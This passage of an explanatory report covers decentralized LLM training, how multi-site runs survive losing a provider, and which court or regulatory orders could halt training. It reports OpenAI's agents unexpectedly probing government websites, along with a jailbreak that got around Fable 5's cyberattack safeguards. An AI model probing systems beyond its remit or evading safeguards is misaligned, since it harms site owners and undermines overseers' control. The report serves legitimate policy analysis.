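| Llama 2 7B | One cluster | 2 trillion | 0.8 × 10^23 | 45.1 | 76.2 | 41.7 |
| Consilience (40 billion) | Internet | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
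| K2 (65 billion, from LLM360) | One cluster | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B performs roughly as well as K2 and Llama 2 70B. It scores higher than both on MMLU and lower than both on HellaSwag, and it took less computation to train than either. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, since the models were trained on different data. Llama 2 was also nearly three years old by then, so matching it is weak evidence of how Covenant-72B would compare with a conventional model from 2026. Still, a run with changing, unvetted participants produced a sound 72-billion-weight model, and anyone can repeat the tests because its weights are public.

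Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of the model separately, after the shared run had ended. It was also competitive with K2's chat model, scoring higher on following instructions (64.7% to 45.5%) and lower on GSM8K (63.9% to 79.0%).

Consilience, from the startup Nous Research, used nearly five times the computation of INTELLECT-1 but scored below it on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran, and its MMLU result was no better than guessing. Unlike the others, Nous Research's network exchanges compressed updates at every step. The scores don't show whether that method, the training data or something else caused the poor results. They also come from a rival project, which tested a checkpoint from the network's first run.

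### Pluralis and the reinforcement learning runs

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B required each contributor to have a server that could hold the whole model, but Pluralis Research's pipeline method does not. Besides its 8-billion-weight model, Pluralis has trained one with 7.5 billion weights through a network of volunteers, according to Epoch AI. Of these projects, Pluralis's comes closest to the popular picture of people training a model on their own computers, though its models are small.

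INTELLECT-2 could use many more machines because it involved a different kind of training. Prime Intellect took QwQ-32B, a finished model with 32 billion weights, and improved it by reinforcement learning. More than 800 nodes took part, and the paper *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the network as open to anyone. Most nodes only generated attempts at problems. The software discarded any group of attempts that was no use for training, which increased the share of the work done by these nodes. Coordinating more than 800 nodes was impressive, but most of the model's ability came from the earlier training of QwQ-32B.

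Prime Intellect returned to centralized training for INTELLECT-3, a larger project of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI expects the run to help make larger decentralized runs possible, because it tested asynchronous reinforcement learning at a larger scale. The choice to centralize also shows that even a company whose business is decentralized training may prefer a single cluster when one is available.

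### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized pre-training runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The factor of 1,000 fits the top of that range, while INTELLECT-1, at the bottom, used closer to 10,000 times less. Covenant-72B, which was still training then, falls inside the range. Lidin and colleagues call it the largest run of its kind in both model size and computation. The computation claim is true by the formula used in the table, but not if an earlier run really reached 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations and red-teaming for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, about 20 times the computation used for Covenant-72B.

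Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in decentralized training runs has grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, while frontier training has grown about 5-fold a year. If both rates held, decentralized runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

Covenant-72B fell short of that pace. It used about eight times the computation of INTELLECT-1 and finished 13 to 16 months later, which is five- to sevenfold growth per year, barely faster than growth at the frontier. Two runs are too few to show that the trend has slowed, but they don't support the faster rate either.

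Epoch AI estimated the speed of Covenant's network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 1/300 of what Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could achieve in training. The estimate for Covenant is probably ten times too high. At the settings Lidin and colleagues report, each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens in 20 minutes, which is 4.2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so 20 participants together reached about 8.5 × 10^16. That would make the Atlanta site about 3,500 times faster, not 300. Comparing chip counts with Colossus 2 gives a similar ratio. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* lists 550,000 accelerators there, all of the B200's generation or its refresh, while 20 Covenant participants with the minimum equipment had 160.

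Epoch AI expects that developers can overcome the technical obstacles and that finding enough computers will be harder. Enough exist in principle, since the largest data centers each hold about 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of the world's stock, and many of the remaining chips may sit idle for long periods. Nobody knows how many of their owners would contribute, so Epoch AI looked at how large two other networks had become.

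Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move, ran at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. A training run at that speed would reach about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the size of GPT-4's. This estimate is generous because Folding@home's volunteers can finish their pieces of work separately, while replicas of a model have to keep combining their results. If training on 10,000 nodes takes six times as much computation as training in a single cluster, as Epoch AI suggests, the run would achieve only as much as a single-cluster run of about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

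Bitcoin gives a much higher ceiling. Epoch AI values the network's mining equipment and buildings at about $30 billion, enough to pay for a gigawatt-scale AI site that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Jaghouar and colleagues at Prime Intellect note that Bitcoin grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years, and suggest that pooled AI training could outgrow any centralized facility if contributors had the right incentives. But Bitcoin's machines can only mine, so the $30 billion shows how much money a network can attract, not how much computing power is available for training. Miners also earn a coin they can sell right away, while contributors to a model need someone to pay them or a model that eventually makes money.

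From these two cases Epoch AI infers that decentralized networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger and, with longer runs, train models with 50 to 5,000 times more computation than today's. It expects this to leave room for three to six more years of fast growth. At a growth rate of 20 times a year, however, developers would use up even the factor of 5,000 in less than three years, well before the trend lines cross. Epoch AI doubts that decentralized runs will catch up with the frontier this decade, and its own numbers seem to support that doubt more strongly than it claims.

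## If one provider's share is halted, does the run stop?

The run usually continues if the developer prepared for the loss and still controls the other sites. Most designs lose minutes or hours, then resume at a slower pace. A run ends for good only if the halted site had the only copy of something the others need, such as some of the model's layers or the latest checkpoint. Losing the coordinator can stop every site at once, but the developer can usually restart it elsewhere.

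| Design of run | An ordinary site goes dark | The coordinator's site goes dark |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronization at every step | All sites stall, then restart from a checkpoint on the remaining chips | The same, once the developer has restarted the control software elsewhere |
| DiLoCo | The other replicas continue if the software tolerates a missing one | Replicas can train alone for a while but cannot combine their work |
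| Pipeline parallelism | The run stops unless another site has a duplicate of the lost layers | Nobody sends work to the remaining sites until a replacement starts |
| Reinforcement learning | Fewer attempts arrive, so the model improves more slowly | The model stops improving until another site takes over the updates |

### Sixty days of work on three sites

Suppose four providers contribute equal computing power to a run with 60 days left, and one of them has to stop. The remaining work is 240 provider-days, which would take three providers 80 days. In general, the new time is the old time divided by the share of computing power that remains. Losing two of the four providers would extend the 60 days to 120, and losing three would extend them to 240. If the halted provider had supplied only a tenth of the computing power, the run would finish in about 67 days.

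The delay also depends on how long the order lasts. If the provider can return after 30 days, the other three will have done 22.5 days' worth of the four providers' work by then. All four then need another 37.5 days, so the run finishes about a week late. An order that lasts longer than 80 days delays this run no more than a permanent one would, because the other three providers will have finished it by then.

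The developer could also keep to the original date and accept a slightly weaker model. In a run planned for 100 days, three sites would complete 85% of the planned computation by day 100. Doing 15% less computation raises the loss by only about 0.8%, according to the scaling formula that Charles and colleagues fitted.

These figures assume that the developer finds no replacement chips and that the switch to three sites takes no time. Whether the second assumption holds depends on the design.

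### Synchronization at every step

Because ordinary data parallelism exchanges gradients at every step, the loss of one site leaves the rest waiting for numbers that never arrive.

Aljbab and Barrak (2026), in *FailBench*, killed one worker process in each of several training designs, with no recovery software running. Every design that needed all workers at each step halted, whether the workers split the data, the layers or the calculations inside a layer. The remaining workers took about ten minutes to detect the loss, because that is the default time limit in PyTorch, the software that ran the training. Lowering the limit to 30 seconds cut the delay to 30 seconds.

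Two looser designs kept running after losing a worker. In one, a central server averages whatever gradients reach it within five seconds. It ran 14% slower after losing one of its seven workers, almost exactly the failed worker's share. In the other, each worker averages its weights only with its neighbors in a ring. That network processed 18% more examples per second after losing a worker, since the failed worker's neighbors had one partner fewer to wait for, but the model learned no faster than in a run without a failure.

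A halted run can restart. The remaining machines form a new group, load the last checkpoint and divide the batches among fewer chips. Developers are used to restarting runs. Aljbab and Barrak note that Meta's training of its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 was interrupted more than 400 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours.

In the example with four providers, suppose the software saves a checkpoint every hour. A sudden halt would then lose half an hour of work on average, plus the ten minutes before the remaining machines time out and the time they take to regroup. Even if the engineers needed a full day to reorganize the run, it would finish in 81 days instead of 80. Stalls add up for a company that has hundreds of failures, but a single stall caused by a regulator would barely delay the run.

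An order may also come with some notice, whereas chips usually fail without warning. In one of Aljbab and Barrak's set-ups, the machines received a two-second warning and saved everything in under a second, though each had only 0.2 gigabytes to save.

Their experiments ran on eight chips, so they are good evidence of which designs halt but poor evidence of how long a large run would take to recover. They observed a run recover or continue in only 10 of the 133 workable combinations of design and recovery method, and calculated the recovery time for the others. One obstacle was PyTorch's time limit, which shuts down the surviving programs before any recovery code can run.

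The same obstacle makes the location of the checkpoints important. Every remaining site has the complete weights in its chips' memory, but those copies disappear if the programs shut down. If that happens and the only checkpoint was at the halted provider, the developer could lose the whole run.

Keeping a second copy takes few resources, however. A full checkpoint of a model with 400 billion weights is about 4.8 terabytes, counting the two running averages that AdamW keeps for each weight. Sending it to another site takes about an hour at 10 Gbps. At the same speed, the 14.8 trillion tokens of DeepSeek-V3's training text, at 4 bytes each, would take about 13 hours. Image and video data would take far longer.

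Some systems copy the training state between machines during the run. *PHOENIX* (2026) describes one that divides the state into shards and loses a shard only if its owner and all the machines with copies fail in the same step. The system can place the copies on different racks, so that a single power or network fault destroys at most one copy. If an order closed the whole building, the copies would help only if some of them were with another provider.

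### DiLoCo with a replica missing

A DiLoCo replica can keep training if the others are lost, but the exchange between replicas is vulnerable. The usual method passes partial sums around a ring of all the replicas, and Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues point out that one broken link can abort the exchange and force a retry. In their variant, replicas average with changing partners, so a missed exchange only leaves the replicas a little less alike. INTELLECT-1 rebuilt its ring as contributors joined and left.

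The closest published case to losing a provider is in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026), which describes training one model on three public supercomputers, Frontier in the United States, LUMI in Finland and Snellius in the Netherlands. Each has its own operator, queue and time limits, so sites became unavailable for administrative as well as technical reasons. In one run, Frontier and LUMI trained together and then dropped out, and Snellius continued alone.

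Their software treats a round with only one site as normal. The coordinator usually applies 70% of the average change, plus momentum, but it applies the whole change if only one site reports. It also rejects any update that started from an old version of the model, so a site that returns after a long absence cannot set back the others' progress.

Every site kept the full dataset, and the coordinator lent out blocks of it for limited periods. If a site stopped responding, its blocks returned to the pool. Had the data been divided in advance, a departing site would have taken its whole share out of the run. In a run of 23.8 hours with four departures, the coordinator took back 25 of the 2,070 blocks it had lent, and the sites did not lose any blocks or train on any twice. When Frontier's first job failed while holding nine blocks, five went to LUMI and four to Frontier's restarted job.

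The coordinator ran on a single rented machine, which also held its record of the blocks, and all four departures were by training sites. If the machine's owner had switched it off, no site could have borrowed more data or combined its results. The sites had their own weights and data, so the developers could have set up another coordinator, but would have needed a copy of the record to avoid repeating or skipping blocks.

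The model had only 600 million weights and performed poorly. The three-site run reached a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for training at one site. A run on just LUMI and Snellius did even worse, at 37.5, so these results give no evidence that the departures caused the gap.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo (Douillard and colleagues, April 2026) is designed to handle missing sites. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each a complete training job with its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. Learners never wait for one another. A central program, the syncer, keeps the shared weights and momentum and runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips.

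Training proceeds as follows:

1. As in Streaming DiLoCo, the weights travel in fragments on a staggered schedule. There are 24 fragments of roughly equal size, each due once every 24 steps, so one is due at every step.
2. Each learner trains with AdamW. After every step it reports to the syncer how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
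3. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits for a quorum, meaning a minimum number of learners that have reported. In most of the tests the quorum was one. The syncer then allows a short grace period, up to the length of one step, for others to report.
4. The syncer collects the fragment from the learners that reported and combines their changes. A missing learner counts for zero.
5. The syncer applies the momentum update and sends the new fragment to all learners. Each one replaces its own version when the new one arrives, without having paused its training.

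The quorum determines whether a lost learner stops the run. If a developer with four learners sets the quorum to four, the syncer waits indefinitely for a missing learner. With a quorum of one, the run continues as long as any learner is working.

A low quorum is risky without the grace period, because the syncer then tends to update the model from one learner at a time. Douillard and colleagues tested this with eight learners on two generations of chip. The average score on image tasks was 37.6 when the syncer waited for all eight learners, 25.7 with a quorum of one, and 37.0 with a quorum of one and the grace period. The chips did useful work 84% of the time when the syncer waited for all eight, compared with 100% in the other two setups.

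Each learner's contribution is also weighted by the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by its number of tokens per step. A learner that has lost half its chips but keeps stepping at the same rate processes half as many tokens, with half as many per step, so its weight falls to a quarter.

A further adjustment keeps updates nearly the same size when the number of learners changes. Different learners' changes are almost at right angles to one another, so their plain average gets shorter as the number of learners grows. If one of four learners left, the average would be about 15% longer. Douillard and colleagues therefore average the lengths and directions separately for most of the model.

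### How a learner comes back

After a short interruption, a learner resumes from its old weights and catches up as new fragments arrive. After a long one, it needs a fresh copy of the weights and AdamW averages from a healthy learner. It connects to the syncer, waits for the first fragment, notes its time stamp and requests the copy. The healthy learner keeps training, and sends the copy once it has received an update with the same time stamp. The returning learner stores any fragments that arrive during the transfer and applies them at the end. The whole procedure has to finish within 24 of the syncer's steps, so that the returning learner isn't too far out of date.

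A brand-new learner joins in the same way, so a developer could add a replacement site without stopping the others.

### The failure tests

To test how the system would behave on far more chips than they had, Douillard and colleagues simulated a timetable of failures for up to 2.4 million chips, assuming that each chip fails once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, that means a failure every 26 seconds. Each failure removed a block of chips, called a slice, which returned after a random delay. The researchers then trained real models on about a thousand chips, following the timetable and shrinking the batches in proportion to the simulated loss of chips.

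They measured goodput, the share of the available machine time that goes into useful training steps. With a single learner, which amounts to ordinary data parallelism, every failure stops the whole system while it regroups. With eight, it stops an eighth of it. The "elastic" versions can continue on fewer slices after regrouping:

| Learners | 150,000 simulated chips | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
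|---|---|---|---|
| 1, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| 1, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 2, elastic | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| 4, elastic | 96% | 82% | 73% |
| 8, elastic | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16, elastic | 99% | 93% | 86% |

With four or more learners, at least one was training 99% of the time or more at every scale.

The failures had little effect on the models' performance. Eight learners trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens under the failures expected with 1.2 million chips. It averaged 69.8 on text tasks and 58.6 on image tasks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary data parallelism without failures. A mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 billion active weights also roughly matched its conventional counterpart.

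The 5-billion-weight model also responded well to fine-tuning, unlike the small model that failed at chat in Acker and colleagues' experiment. After the same light fine-tuning, it scored higher than the conventional model on grade-school math (28.7 to 23.8), the same on programming (22.0), and lower on MMLU-Pro (18.3 to 21.4), a harder version of the MMLU exam.

These are the best tests available, but the failures in them were small, random and temporary, while an order would remove a whole provider at once, possibly for months. In a separate experiment that comes closer to this, Douillard and colleagues trained a 2-billion-weight model with four permanent learners and up to twelve others that repeatedly left and rejoined, as if spare chips were available only at night. The model scored about the same as one trained by the four alone, and training took 62% as long. But these departures were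 planned and temporary, and the model was tiny by frontier standards.

In one experiment, eight learners physically spread across four regions of the United States trained a 12-billion-weight model about as fast as eight learners in one data center. Ordinary data parallelism over the same distances was more than 10 times slower, but Douillard and colleagues hadn't reserved extra bandwidth for it, which a large company would do. The comparison measured speed and did not involve failures.

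### If the syncer goes

None of Douillard and colleagues' tests removed the syncer, which they argue is unlikely to fail because it runs on stable, ordinary processors. But a court order applies regardless of how reliable a machine is, and a provider that closes a customer's account also cuts off access to those processors.

The syncer has one part per learner, and the design assumes that a learner's part keeps working when the learner fails. That is reasonable if a chip breaks, but if each part ran in the same building as its learner, halting a provider would stop both. Because the parts have to combine their fragments with one another, the remaining ones would probably stall until the developer reconfigured them. A cautious developer would put the whole syncer with one provider, but halting that provider would then disrupt the run most.

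If the run lost its syncer, each learner could continue alone, but their weights would drift apart. To resume synchronized training, the developer would start a new syncer from a checkpoint. Each learner saves its own state to its own directory, and the syncer saves the shared weights and the momentum. A failed learner is left out and later gets a copy from a peer. If the syncer's checkpoint was also lost, the developer could rebuild the shared weights from any learner and restart the momentum from zero. That would probably reduce quality for a while, but nobody has measured by how much.

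### Pipeline parallelism

When each site has only some of the model's layers, losing even an ordinary site can stop the run. Aljbab and Barrak tested an eight-stage pipeline that would have broken if any stage was lost, and training halted when they killed one. The remedy is to give every stage to more than one site.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, over 40 days. The model was divided into seven stages, and many workers ran copies of each. Lightweight programs called trainers sent every sample through one worker per stage, favoring faster workers and skipping any that didn't respond. The trainers also stored the intermediate results, so little was lost when a worker vanished. The run had 330 contributors and continued through 607 departures, about 15 a day. Per unit of computing power, it processed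 63% as many tokens as a conventional cluster of H100s.

The run can continue if another provider holds a duplicate of the halted provider's part of the model, but its speed depends on where the duplicates are. Suppose the four providers in the earlier example split a model into two stages, with A and B each running the first half and C and D the second. If A halts, B has to process the first half for everyone. The run drops to half speed, C and D idle half the time, and the remaining 60 days of work take 120. To cut that to 80 days, the developer has to copy the first half's weights from B to some of the chips at C or D, so that each stage has one and a half providers' worth of power. If A had held the only copy of the first half, the run could continue only from a checkpoint stored somewhere else.

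Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that Pluralis-8B still depended on Pluralis in several ways. The company's software admitted every new worker and assigned it to a stage that needed help. Without that service, existing workers could have continued, but the network would have shrunk by about 15 workers a day. New workers also got their starting weights from checkpoints that Pluralis kept in cloud storage.

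The third dependence was on Pluralis's own machines, which did all the averaging when workers on the same stage averaged their weights every 20 steps. If a result failed to come back, a worker kept its local weights and continued. But a worker that failed in two of its last three averaging rounds shut itself down, because its weights would otherwise drift away from the rest. So if Pluralis's machines had gone offline, the contributors' computers would probably have shut themselves down soon afterward, without anyone ordering them to.

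### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the small group of machines that updates the weights is also called the learner. It does a different job from the learners in Decoupled DiLoCo, which are all alike.

Suppose a run has five equal sites, four that generate attempts and one learner, the same ratio of computing power as in INTELLECT-2. If one of the four halts, the learner receives a quarter fewer attempts. If attempts are the bottleneck, 60 days of work again take 80. If the learner halts instead, the other four sites can keep generating attempts, but the weights no longer change, so halting a fifth of the chips stops all progress.

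The developer can recover by turning one of the generating sites into the learner. That leaves three to generate attempts, so the remaining work takes 80 days in this case too, plus the time needed to switch. The generating sites already have the model's weights, though these may be a few updates old. They do not have the learner's AdamW averages, so without a checkpoint the new learner would have to rebuild them. The problems and the program that scores the attempts are small enough to copy in advance.

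This account follows from how the method works. Kryś et al. and Rahman both discuss spreading the later stages of training over distant computers, but neither tested what happens when a learner disappears.

### What each surviving site holds

After one provider halts, the others may still have everything needed to use the model as well as to finish training it:

| Design of run | At each surviving site |
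|---|---|
| Synchronization at every step | The full weights, identical everywhere, and usually the AdamW averages |
| DiLoCo | The full weights, slightly different at each site between exchanges, and that site's AdamW averages |
| Pipeline parallelism | The weights of that site's layers only |
| Reinforcement learning | The full weights, possibly a few updates old; the AdamW averages only at the learner |

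A run with four DiLoCo sites and a syncer has five complete copies of the model, even before anyone saves a checkpoint. Closing one provider's account removes one of them. Any one of the remaining copies would be enough to finish the run in 240 days, fine-tune the model as it stands or offer it to customers.

A pipeline site has much less, because half of a model's layers cannot answer a question and the site can't rebuild the other half from them. Avraham and colleagues present this as a virtue of Pluralis-8B and state that no single party ever had the complete weights. That seems right for the contributors, who each had one of the seven stages, and for the trainers, which had none. It is harder to accept for Pluralis, because its machines saved the stages' checkpoints to cloud storage for newcomers to download, and the company could presumably have assembled the whole model from them.

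The two designs can also be combined. In Rahman's simulations, a DiLoCo replica may be a group of small sites that split one copy of the model between them as a pipeline. Halting one site breaks its group's pipeline, but the other groups continue, each with a complete model across its sites. An inspector who examined a single site would find only part of the model.

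## Whom can an order bind when several companies or countries host a run?

An order to the developer covers every site in a run, because the developer can stop the work at all of them, while an order to one host covers only that host's machines. Courts can also punish people who knowingly help a developer disobey, and export and sanctions laws contain similar rules, so other hosts may have to stop once they learn of the order. A foreign host with no business in the ordering country is the hardest to reach directly. As of mid-November 2026 there was no public record of a government or court suspending a training run, so most of the evidence comes from orders on other subjects and from the wording of the laws.

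### The directive to Anthropic

The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026 went to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The two products share one underlying model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a smaller group.

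*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone. It believed the government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use in cyberattacks. Anthropic disputed the danger, arguing that the technique had found only minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find.

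The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell a single company that it needs a license for a particular export. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of BIS told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not have to.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter, a section of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technologies and a regulation on exports that might serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person in the world.

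It is also doubtful that using a model is an export. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question, receives an answer and never sees the weights. Commerce might reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. But the export rules don't treat giving a foreign national compiled software as an export of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from the compiled software.

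No court settled the matter before the government lifted the restrictions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Three days later, a second letter allowed approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Commerce withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address Commerce's concern about foreign access.

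Commerce sent its letter to one company and did not need to list the hosts. When Anthropic switched the models off, other companies' products that relied on them lost access too. The National Law Review still advised businesses to check whether any intermediary was routing requests to the suspended models, since a developer's customers and resellers do not always know which models they are using.

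Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the license requirement would not have stopped the company from training a new one. The requirement could have slowed training indirectly because, if read broadly, it might also have covered foreign employees who build and maintain a company's AI infrastructure.

Export law might suit some multi-site training better than it suited access. Setting up a DiLoCo site abroad requires sending the model itself across a border, and the Harvard Law Review essay treats access to weights as probably a release of technology. A letter requiring a license to send an unfinished model's weights abroad would therefore face fewer objections than the June letter did. It would cut off the foreign sites, but the American ones could continue. However, the control list has no entry for model weights, because the Trump administration abandoned the rule that would have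 created one, and the export regulations generally don't apply to material that a project has already published.

### Attempts to stop training

Several plaintiffs have asked courts to stop developers from training models. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on September 28 he asked a state court in Highlands County to halt the company's development work (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). The request names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company, and would allow new models only with third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

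In October, eight states sued OpenAI in courts around the country. They want the courts to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. On November 12, a group of nonprofits that included Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's law on unfair business practices. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes these suits and Florida's motion, which it reports was still pending.

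The defendants in these cases are developers, and an order against them would not need to name any data centers. But the phrase "aligned with human values" could be a problem because it gives neither the company nor a judge a clear test of when training may resume. Rule 65(d)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires federal courts to describe the forbidden acts "in reasonable detail," and a vague order is hard to enforce in any court.

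The training pause that OpenAI announced in September was voluntary. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses AI model training after agents probe government websites* that it followed unexpected behavior by the company's agents on federal websites. OpenAI's spokesman told reporters the company would resume only once it had additional safeguards. The pause is good evidence that a large developer can halt its most advanced training when it wants to, but a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

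A Brazilian order dealt with training more directly than the June directive did. In July 2024 the country's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it failed to comply. The authority lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta presented a compliance plan. The order applied to Meta wherever its computers were, but it left the company free to train on other data.

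### What Article 93 and SB 1047 cover

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models. It uses the word "provider" for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, not for the owner of the computers. The official text, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* reproduces, allows the Commission to request three kinds of measures from that company:

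- steps to comply with the Act's duties on documentation, copyright and the appointment of a European representative
- measures to reduce risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it

Under Article 101, a company that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

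The market measures cannot stop a training run. SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes the EU AI Act's definition of making a model available, which is supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market as part of a commercial activity. A model still in training is not yet being supplied, so there is nothing to restrict. If a data center in the EU trains a model for an American company, the request would go to the company rather than the data center, because Article 93 is addressed to the developer.

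The power to request measures against risk is broader, and the Article does not define those measures, so the Commission could try to argue that they include a pause in training. It might have an easier path if a developer volunteered the pause. The Commission may open a "structured dialogue" before making a request, and if the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding. The text does not rule out a commitment to stop training, but the developer would have to offer it.

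California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, dealt explicitly with training. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the text. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and any copies or modified versions under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to describe the conditions under which it would do so.

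This duty did not depend on where the computers were, so a developer with sites at three cloud providers would have needed a way to stop all three. It also covered copies of the model, including checkpoints the developer had begun to use elsewhere, but not copies that someone else controlled.

A second duty applied to the companies that ran large clusters. According to an analysis by a California Assembly committee, they had to identify their customers and be able to shut down any resources that were training an advanced model. Each operator needed only to be able to switch off its own machines, which avoided the mistake of asking one cloud provider to stop a whole run.

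But the definition of a cluster left a gap. It used the same threshold as the American reporting rule of 2023, 10^20 operations per second, and counted machines together only if "data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second" connected them. If slower links joined their sites, three operators with 40,000 H100s each would again have fallen below the threshold, and none would have had the duty. DiLoCo can work over such links. Ordinary data parallelism on a very large model needs faster ones, so a run of that kind might have made the three sites count as one cluster, unless a court decided that "data center networking" means only the links inside a building.

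The bill required companies to have an off switch, but a state official who wanted one used would still have had to persuade the developer or a court. It is still a useful example for drafters because it put duties on both the developer and the hosts.

### When helpers are bound too

A court order to stop doing something is an injunction, and whoever disobeys it risks punishment for contempt. In U.S. federal courts, Rule 65(d)(2) limits an injunction to people with actual notice of it who are:

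- parties to the case
- the parties' officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys
- others "in active concert or participation" with any of these people

Florida's rules of civil procedure have almost the same list.

Suppose a federal court orders a developer to stop a run hosted by three cloud providers, and the developer ignores the order. Whoever won the order can send each provider a copy. A provider that reads it and keeps running the job may then be in active concert with the developer, even though nobody sued that provider.

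A court order against A alone does not bind the others, because B and C are not helping A by continuing to train, and the developer is not acting through A when it moves work to them. They would be bound only in cases such as A passing the job to B to get around the order.

In *Alemite v. Staff* (1930), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a court cannot "enjoin the world at large", and that an order does not bind a person who acts independently of the defendant. But the Supreme Court said in *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945) that defendants may not defeat an order by having others do what it forbids for them.

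It is less certain whether a host counts as a participant if it only continues its usual service after an order. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a federal appeals court declined to make a complaints website remove posts that another court had ordered their authors to take down, because the website had done nothing to help the authors after the order except leave the posts up. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), a New York federal court held that an order against a pirate music site also bound Cloudflare, which helps deliver websites to their visitors, because Cloudflare knew of the order and kept providing its services to the site.

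A cloud provider that hosts training is more like Cloudflare, because it continuously supplies chips and electricity, and the run at its site would stop without them. Its best defense would probably be ignorance, since it may know that a customer is using 10,000 chips without knowing which model the customer is training. A notice that identified the customer's account would weaken that defense.

Rule 65's provision on helpers generally matters only when the developer disobeys the order. If the developer stops the run, the cloud providers have no forbidden training to assist.

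### Evasion clauses in export and sanctions law

An order from an agency such as Commerce does not rely on Rule 65. Section 764.2 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, makes it a violation to cause or aid a forbidden act, to conspire with others to commit one, or to act with intent to evade the regulations or an order under them. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

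These clauses would have applied to the June directive. A cloud provider that knew of the directive and secretly gave foreign customers access to Fable 5 could itself have faced penalties, as could a reseller that set up an American shell company to buy access for them.

A developer can evade only a restriction that an order actually imposes. If an order forbids sending weights abroad and the developer continues training at home, it is obeying the order, even if the official who signed it hoped to end the whole run.

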